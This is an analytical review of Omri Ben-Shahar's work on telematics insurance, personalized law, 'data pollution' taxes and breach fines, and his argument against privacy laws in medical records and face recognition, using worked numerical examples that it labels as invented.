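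His argument about fairness has a strong starting point, because the old way of setting prices is hard on the poor. He cites a report that drivers with poor credit pay 122% more than those with the best credit, or $1,566 a year. Drivers can brake more gently, but they can't quickly acquire a good credit score. The Consumer Federation of America (2021) agrees that tracking how people drive could in theory replace factors such as credit scores, but so far it may only add to them. At the insurer Jin and Vasserman studied, tracked and untracked customers started from the same price, which still reflected their credit records, and the insurer applied the tracking discount to that price.

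Critics also worry about people who work night shifts, since many insurers charge more for driving at night. Ben-Shahar replies that weekday crashes peak between 4 and 8 in the evening, but that is because so many people are on the road then. According to a figure in his footnotes, half of traffic deaths happen at night, although only a quarter of driving does. Night driving is about three times as deadly for the same amount of driving, so an insurer that prices risk accurately will charge night workers more. His better reply is that poorer people drive less, so a price based partly on miles would save many of them money, though California already allows insurers to count miles.

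Anya Prince (2026), in *Tel-AI-Matic Privacy*, shares much of Ben-Shahar's optimism. She thinks current tracking can make driving safer and reduce discrimination in insurance. But she sees a danger in insurers feeding ever more data into AI systems that look for anything correlated with risk, because driving data can reveal a person's health and other sensitive traits. This is a problem for Ben-Shahar, who defends tracking on the ground that hard braking and texting actually cause crashes. An insurer that charged more for regular trips to a clinic would again be guessing from personal traits, using much more intimate information than a credit score.

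### Personalized law

Ben-Shahar's most ambitious proposal is for lawmakers to use personal data to tailor legal rules to individuals, as insurers do with premiums. He developed it with Ariel Porat, a scholar of contract and accident law, in the articles "Personalizing Negligence Law" (2016) and "Personalizing Mandatory Rules in Contract Law" (2019) and the book *Personalized Law* (2021). Speed limits, drinking ages, consumer rights and medical warnings would differ from person to person. Lawmakers would choose the goals, and an algorithm would use data to set each person's rules.

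Under negligence law, a driver who injures someone usually has to pay if they took less care than a reasonable person would have. Courts make some exceptions, such as for children, but mostly hold everyone to the same standard, partly because they have had no good way to measure each person's abilities. Ben-Shahar and Porat think data can now provide those measurements.

Suppose a driver can take up to three precautions on a trip: slowing down, leaving a longer gap and checking every side street. Each is worth taking only if the harm it prevents outweighs the time and effort it takes. The numbers in the table are invented.

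| Driver | Harm prevented by the first, second and third precautions | Cost of each precaution | Precautions worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $12, $6, $3 | $5 | 2 |
| Twice as dangerous | $24, $12, $6 | $5 | 3 |
| Half as dangerous | $6, $3, $1.50 | $5 | 1 |
| Average risk, but more skilled at taking care | $12, $6, $3 | $2 | 3 |
| Twice as dangerous, and finds care difficult | $24, $12, $6 | $10 | 2 |

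A uniform rule would require two precautions from everyone. The safest driver would then spend $5 on a second precaution that prevents only $3 of harm, while the dangerous driver in the second row could skip a third precaution that would prevent $6 of harm for $5. A personalized standard would require more of dangerous drivers because their care does more good, and more of skilled ones because care costs them less. But many bad drivers, like the one in the last row, are dangerous because they find driving difficult. Their danger is a reason to raise the standard and their difficulty is a reason to lower it, so a court would need good estimates of both to know whether to change it at all.

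The contract article applies the same reasoning to consumer protection. A right to return goods costs sellers money, so they raise the price for everyone. Customers who never return anything therefore pay for those who often do. Ben-Shahar and Porat would give stronger rights to people who need them and weaker ones to people who don't. But if sellers can charge each customer for their own protection, those who need it most will pay the most. If sellers can't, they will have a reason to avoid those customers.

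The most obvious objection is that people should be equal before the law. Ben-Shahar and Porat answer that a uniform rule also treats people unequally in practice, because it suits some much better than others. Under their system, everyone would face the same formula, and lawmakers could adjust it if it fell too heavily on disadvantaged groups. That answer is fair when the formula uses a person's own conduct, such as a record of speeding, but much weaker when it uses what similar people tend to do. In his work on car insurance, Ben-Shahar criticizes prices based on group averages because not all men drive badly. A legal duty based on such averages has the same fault, and people can't avoid it by switching providers, as they can with insurance.

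People might also manipulate the system. If the law holds skilled drivers to a stricter standard, a driver may hide their skill or not bother to acquire it. The authors reply that lawmakers can rely on traits that are hard to fake, and that few people would give up the other benefits of skill for a slightly easier legal duty. This is convincing for driving, where a better driver is also less likely to die, but less so for a consumer who could get stronger rights by seeming a little more gullible online.

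On privacy, they argue that companies already hold much of the necessary data and use it for profit, so the law might as well use it for the public good. But a state can fine or imprison people, while a company can usually only refuse a sale or raise a price. Many people who are happy to share data with a shop may not want the police or the courts to have it.

Niva Elkin-Koren and Michal Gal, two Israeli law professors, argued in "The Chilling Effect of Governance-by-Data on Data Markets" (2019) that if people know lawmakers will use what they reveal to companies, they may reveal less, or behave differently while a device is recording. The data would then become less accurate for both companies and lawmakers. Evidence from car insurance suggests that this risk is serious. Ben-Shahar reports that only 22% of policyholders had a tracked policy in 2022, although many of the others would have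 received a discount. Even fewer might accept a tracker if courts could use its readings to hold them to a higher standard of care after a crash. Lawmakers could make tracking compulsory, but they would then have to justify taking the data from people who had refused to give it.

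## What is data pollution, and who should pay for it?

Data pollution is Ben-Shahar's term for the harm that collecting and using personal data does to third parties and public institutions. His work on car insurance dealt with a benefit to others, who are safer when a tracked driver slows down, but one person's data can also hurt people who never agreed to share theirs. *Data Pollution* (Ben-Shahar, 2018), a draft of an article published in 2019, compares this harm to industrial pollution. It proposes a tax that falls mainly on the people who give data away, and fines for companies that let it leak.

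### Harm to other people

Privacy law deals mainly with harm to the person whose data a company takes. Ben-Shahar thinks the larger harm may fall on others, and his main example is the 2016 American presidential election. Facebook let outsiders use its database of personal information, and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica may have used it to spread false ads more effectively. Many voters who saw the ads may have been satisfied with their vote, but if the ads distorted the result, they harmed everyone who had to live with it, including people who had never used Facebook. Ben-Shahar does not show that the ads changed the result, so the example illustrates this kind of harm without establishing its size.

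The fitness app Strava published a map of where its users exercised, and clusters of activity in places like the Sahara revealed secret American military sites. Other harms affect particular people. When Google scanned Gmail messages, it also scanned mail from people who had chosen not to use Gmail. Anyone who takes a home DNA test reveals facts about their relatives. In the published version, available in Russian as *Data Pollution* (2022), Ben-Shahar adds that personalized news can divide a society even when nobody misuses the data.

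The 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company, is a harder case for the theory because the most obvious victims were the 143 million people whose financial records thieves stole. Ben-Shahar replies that they bear only a small part of the cost. American law limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorized charges to $50, so banks and shops cover most of the losses from fraud and recover them through higher fees and prices, which careful customers pay as much as careless ones. This is an externality, a cost that falls on people who took no part in the decision. But the victims' own losses, worry and wasted time are still a large part of the harm.

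### The privacy paradox

People say in surveys that they value their privacy highly, but they give up personal data for very little. Scholars call this the privacy paradox and often explain it by saying that people do not understand the risks. Ben-Shahar thinks there may be no contradiction. If people worry about what data collection does to society but expect little harm to themselves, they can sensibly want tougher laws and still use free apps. If they gave up the apps, they would lose a useful service and barely help anyone else.

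As indirect evidence, he points out that adult websites and cloud storage services, where a leak would hurt the customer directly, promise tighter protection than most. But that also fits the ordinary view that people protect their privacy when the danger is obvious. The surveys he cites cover privacy and data security in general, so they cannot distinguish people's worry about themselves from their worry about society. A better test would have people choose between a rule protecting only their own data and one protecting everybody's. He also mentions a rival explanation, that people do not bother to protect their data because they expect it to get out anyway through friends and other companies.

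### Why contracts, consent and lawsuits fail

An app company and its user have no reason to bargain over harm to strangers. Users can't even bargain well over their own data, because they can't see how carefully a company protects it and, after a fraud, rarely know which company leaked it. Ratings don't help much. One service gave Facebook and Strava an A because it measured whether apps did what people expected, and Ben-Shahar suspects that people expected very little privacy. A company with excellent security may also avoid advertising it, because the ads could remind customers of the danger and put them off the product.

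This argument goes further than his experiment on privacy notices, because even someone who understood a notice perfectly could not consent for a stranger.

Lawsuits fail for several reasons. A victim of identity theft may have data in many leaked databases and be unable to prove which one the thief used. Most courts refuse to award damages for the risk of future fraud, and one federal appeals court would not even count the money people had spent monitoring their accounts. Harm to an election has no obvious plaintiff. Private lawsuits failed to control industrial pollution for much the same reasons, and Ben-Shahar concludes that data also needs public regulation.

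### Limits on collection

Environmental agencies limit what factories may emit. The equivalent for data would be rules on what companies may collect, how they may use it and when they must delete it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already contains such rules. For example, a shop may record purchases to recommend other products, but may not collect its customers' driving licence details or lists of friends.

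Regulators have to decide in advance which uses of data will do more harm than good, which is difficult because nobody knows everything a database might reveal. Researchers found that internet searches, which had been collected for other purposes, could help detect epidemics. A ban on recording race might prevent some discrimination, but it would also make discrimination harder to find.

Regulators could instead issue permits case by case, as they do for discharges into rivers. They would learn more about each company's plans, but Ben-Shahar expects delays and too many refusals, since people notice the harm from a bad approval more than the loss from a bad refusal. Letting companies trade permits worked well for sulphur dioxide from power plants. With data, though, the danger often comes from combining information, so trading would let a company buy permits the rules were meant to deny it.

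He is more interested in limits aimed at the largest companies. If bigger databases do disproportionately more harm to outsiders, governments would have a reason to limit the size of Amazon, Facebook and Google even without evidence of harm to competition. Such limits would also spare small companies the compliance costs that large ones can easily afford.

### A tax on data

A Pigouvian tax equals the harm an activity does to outsiders, so the activity continues only if it is worth more than that harm. The invented figures below show what three kinds of data about one user are worth to a fitness company each year, and the harm each does to other people. For simplicity, the user doesn't mind sharing any of them.

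| Data | Value to company | Harm to others | No tax | Tax equal to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workout times | $4.00 | $0.50 | collects | collects |
| Precise location | $3.00 | $2.00 | collects | collects |
| Contact list | $1.00 | $5.00 | collects | stops |

Without a tax, the company collects everything. It gains $8 and does $7.50 of harm, so society is only 50 cents better off. With the tax, it gives up the contact list. The remaining data is worth $7 and does $2.50 of harm, which leaves society $4.50 better off. The tax only moves money from the company to the government, so it doesn't change this total. To set the tax, regulators need to know only the harm. A ban on collecting contacts would have the same result, but regulators would also have to know what the contacts were worth.

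The harm is hard to measure. Scientists can estimate the damage from a ton of carbon, but nobody has a comparable figure for a contact list or a distorted election. If officials in the example put the harm from location data at $4 instead of $2, the company would stop collecting it and society would lose $1. A correct tax would also have to account for the benefits data brings to outsiders, which companies can't always charge for.

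Ben-Shahar accepts that a precise tax may be impossible and suggests starting with a small one, which would at least make companies ask whether they need everything they collect. He would charge more for sensitive data and for data unrelated to the service, so a hospital would pay less for health records than a gym, and a gym less than a social network. A small tax would discourage companies from hoarding nearly worthless data, but not from collecting data that is both profitable and harmful. In the example, a tax of 10 cents an item would change nothing, because even the contact list is worth $1.

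In economic theory, it makes little difference whether the company or the user pays the tax, since the price adjusts. Ben-Shahar would still rather tax users, because they expose their friends and relatives as well as themselves. He thinks someone with 1,000 Facebook friends should therefore pay more than someone with 100. With a visible charge, people would also learn that they were exchanging their data for the service, which many don't realize. He says less about poorer users, who may choose a "free" service because they can't afford a paid one, and a tax would make that choice more expensive.

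He also opposes proposals to make companies pay people for their data, such as one by Eric Posner and Glen Weyl. A payment from the company to the user does nothing for anyone else, and he compares it to paying people to pollute.

### Fines for breaches and compulsory insurance

Ben-Shahar would also fine companies that let data leak. The fine would equal the expected harm, so no victim would have to prove which leak caused a particular fraud. He starts with an average loss of about $1,500 per victim of identity theft, and estimates that 14 to 30% of people whose Social Security numbers leak become victims. Multiplying these gives a fine of $210 to $450 per person exposed.

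For the 143 million people in the Equifax breach, that would come to between $30 billion and $64 billion. Yet Ben-Shahar says that the total fines on all companies should equal the total harm, and he cites an estimate of $16.8 billion for a year of identity fraud in the United States. A breach can cause fraud for many years, which explains some of the difference. But many of those people would have suffered identity theft anyway, since about 15% of Americans do at some point in their lives. The fine should cover only the extra risk from the breach. If the breach added 2 percentage points (an invented figure), Equifax would owe $30 a person, or about $4.3 billion. Regulators would still have to estimate how much harm the breach caused, though estimating it for a large group is easier than proving it for one victim.

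Many companies couldn't pay such fines, so he would require them to buy insurance. This extends his work with Logue on insurers as regulators. Cyber-insurers already rate their customers' security, advise them on weaknesses and sometimes test their systems by trying to break in. A company with poor security would pay a higher premium, which would work like a tax on risk. But insurers would have no reason to prevent the use of Facebook data to mislead voters unless the law also penalized it.

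### Earlier writers and critics

Two law professors had already compared data problems with pollution. Dennis Hirsch wrote about protecting people's "inner environment", and Michael Froomkin called mass surveillance "privacy pollution". Both treated the observed person's loss of privacy as the externality. Froomkin wanted those planning surveillance to publish reports modelled on environmental impact statements, and Hirsch wanted companies to find their own cheap ways of meeting privacy goals. Ben-Shahar instead looks for harm to people other than the one who supplied the data, which is closer to what economists normally mean by an externality.

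But Ben-Shahar goes too far in saying that others had "entirely neglected" the problem. He acknowledges that James Nehf recognized in 2003 that data breaches impose costs beyond the people directly affected. Paul Schwartz and Julie Cohen had also argued that people need privacy to take part freely in democratic life. Ben-Shahar answers that the social harm in these theories still begins with an injury to individuals. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't make privacy law irrelevant to data pollution. A rule that stops a company from passing on personal data can protect an election even if it was written only to protect individuals. Ben-Shahar himself accepts that limits like those in the GDPR could have covered Facebook's transfer of data to Cambridge Analytica.

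Ronen Avraham reviewed the draft warmly for Jotwell, *The Journal of Things We Like (Lots)*. Ben-Shahar thanks him in the draft, so he wasn't a complete outsider. Avraham thought the draft's main contribution was to show that people who share their data are polluters as well as victims. He saw several limits to the comparison with pollution. People who share data often expose particular friends and relatives, which he thought was more like second-hand smoke than factory smoke. He added that data has benefits for outsiders, that leaked data can't be cleaned up, and that there is no good equivalent of tradable permits.

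Avraham wrote that readers must work out which remedy Ben-Shahar prefers, though Ben-Shahar calls a data tax perhaps the most promising in the draft's conclusion. Avraham himself proposed another way to make users pay. Someone who clicks on a malicious link and infects their friends' computers could be legally liable for the damage, with insurance to cover it and help prevent it.

### *Fear of Data*

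Ben-Shahar turns from the harms of data to its benefits in *Fear of Data*, forthcoming from Harvard University Press. A bookseller lists the book under its earlier title, due about 5 January 2027. The publisher's description calls many privacy laws "worse than useless". In the 2018 draft, Ben-Shahar had said he was not calling for less concern about privacy.

In two chapters presented at New York University, Ben-Shahar accuses lawmakers of "data precautionism". He uses the term for restricting a technology because of what might go wrong, without weighing its benefits, and keeping the restrictions after experience has shown that the benefits outweigh the harms. His main examples are driver tracking, health records and face recognition.

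American hospitals generally need a patient's written permission to share identifiable records with researchers, and ethics boards often require new permission for each study. Many former patients never answer. In one study, 96% agreed when they could do so orally, but only 34% did after federal privacy rules required a more formal process. Those who agreed under the new rules were older and less likely to die, so research based on them would be misleading about patients in general. These results are good evidence that consent rules can damage research, and Ben-Shahar reasonably doubts that patients gain much control from a long form they don't read.

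His estimates of lives lost are less convincing. He cites research by the economists Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker suggesting that a complete switch from paper to electronic records could have saved as many as 6,400 American babies a year. They found that a 10% increase in adoption prevented at least 16 deaths per 100,000 births. The 6,400 figure comes from multiplying that by ten and applying it to about four million births a year, which assumes that each further increase helps as much as the first. Privacy laws were also only one reason for slow adoption. Another study by the same economists found that these laws reduced adoption by 24%. Ben-Shahar acknowledges that American hospitals have since switched to electronic records, so this harm is mostly in the past.

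He also estimates that consent rules caused nearly 9,000 deaths in the 1980s because they delayed a trial of a heart attack treatment by eight months. But the patients in that trial were consenting to take an experimental drug, and the form described its risks. The case may show that ethics rules can be deadly, but it is little evidence of the harm done by keeping medical records private.

He gives a more direct example from Malawi, where electronic records helped clinics follow up with HIV patients who had missed treatment. Deaths fell by 28% within five years, and by 44% among children under 10. Some patients refused electronic records because they feared neighbours would learn of their diagnosis. Ben-Shahar takes that fear seriously but points out that refusal could endanger the patients' children and other people. He would limit who could see the records, which seems better than ignoring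 the stigma or doing without the records.

Ben-Shahar's case for face recognition is mainly about human trafficking. Twenty-one state attorneys general told Congress that one tool had helped identify more than 18,000 victims and 6,000 traffickers. In 2023, the Department of Homeland Security used another tool to identify 311 children in sexual abuse images. Ben-Shahar admits he has only a "collage of reports" and no precise estimate of the benefit. Investigators might have found some of these victims by other means, but it is hard to believe the technology made no difference.

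Critics of facial recognition fear mistakes and mass surveillance. American police have wrongly arrested several Black men after false matches, and one of them, Nijeer Parks, spent ten days in jail. Ben-Shahar blames officers who treated a match as proof instead of a lead. He argues that privacy rules made the early errors worse by limiting the supply of varied faces for training the software. He says that even committed privacy advocates admit the bias problem "is solved", but in the passage he quotes, the journalist Kashmir Hill says only that leading developers have focused on addressing it.

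Ben-Shahar would allow face recognition for serious crimes but not for offenses like littering in a park. The European Union's restrictions contain an exception for trafficking and child exploitation, but he objects to them because he thinks the safeguards make the exception nearly useless. He cites an EU data protection official's warning about a proposed law, but no cases of police being refused permission.

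His own theory of data pollution gives regulators a good reason for caution. Leaked data can't be cleaned up, and people can't replace their faces the way they can replace a stolen credit card. Successful rescues show that the technology is useful today, but not how a future government would use a database of everyone's face. His argument that regulators should count the benefits is more persuasive than his suggestion that experience has settled the question.

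### Algorithms and liability

Ben-Shahar treats discrimination by algorithms as a form of data pollution, because it harms society as well as the people it affects directly. But he thinks algorithms are often easier to correct than people. Amazon built a recruiting program that disfavoured women because it had learned to copy the company's human recruiters. The company found the bias and dropped the program, and Ben-Shahar asks why anyone would prefer the recruiters. He would let developers use data on race to find and remove bias during training, but leave race out when the system makes decisions.

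This works only if someone with access to the system looks for the bias and has a reason to fix it. Amazon could test its own program, but a rejected applicant usually can't. He also writes that developers can remove any bias they trace to particular variables. That is easier with an insurance formula than with a large neural network, where no single variable may be responsible.

He says much less about who should pay when an automated system hurts someone. In the two chapters, he writes only that if platforms design data-based applications that injure users, the law could hold them liable and still keep the benefits of the general rule that protects platforms from lawsuits. The detailed scheme of fines and compulsory insurance in *Data Pollution* is for companies that leak data, and he does not extend it in either work to a car that crashes or a program that wrongly rejects a loan. Someone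 could adapt it to such cases, but it would need changes, because it is designed for harms that nobody can trace, and the victim of a crash usually knows which car was involved.
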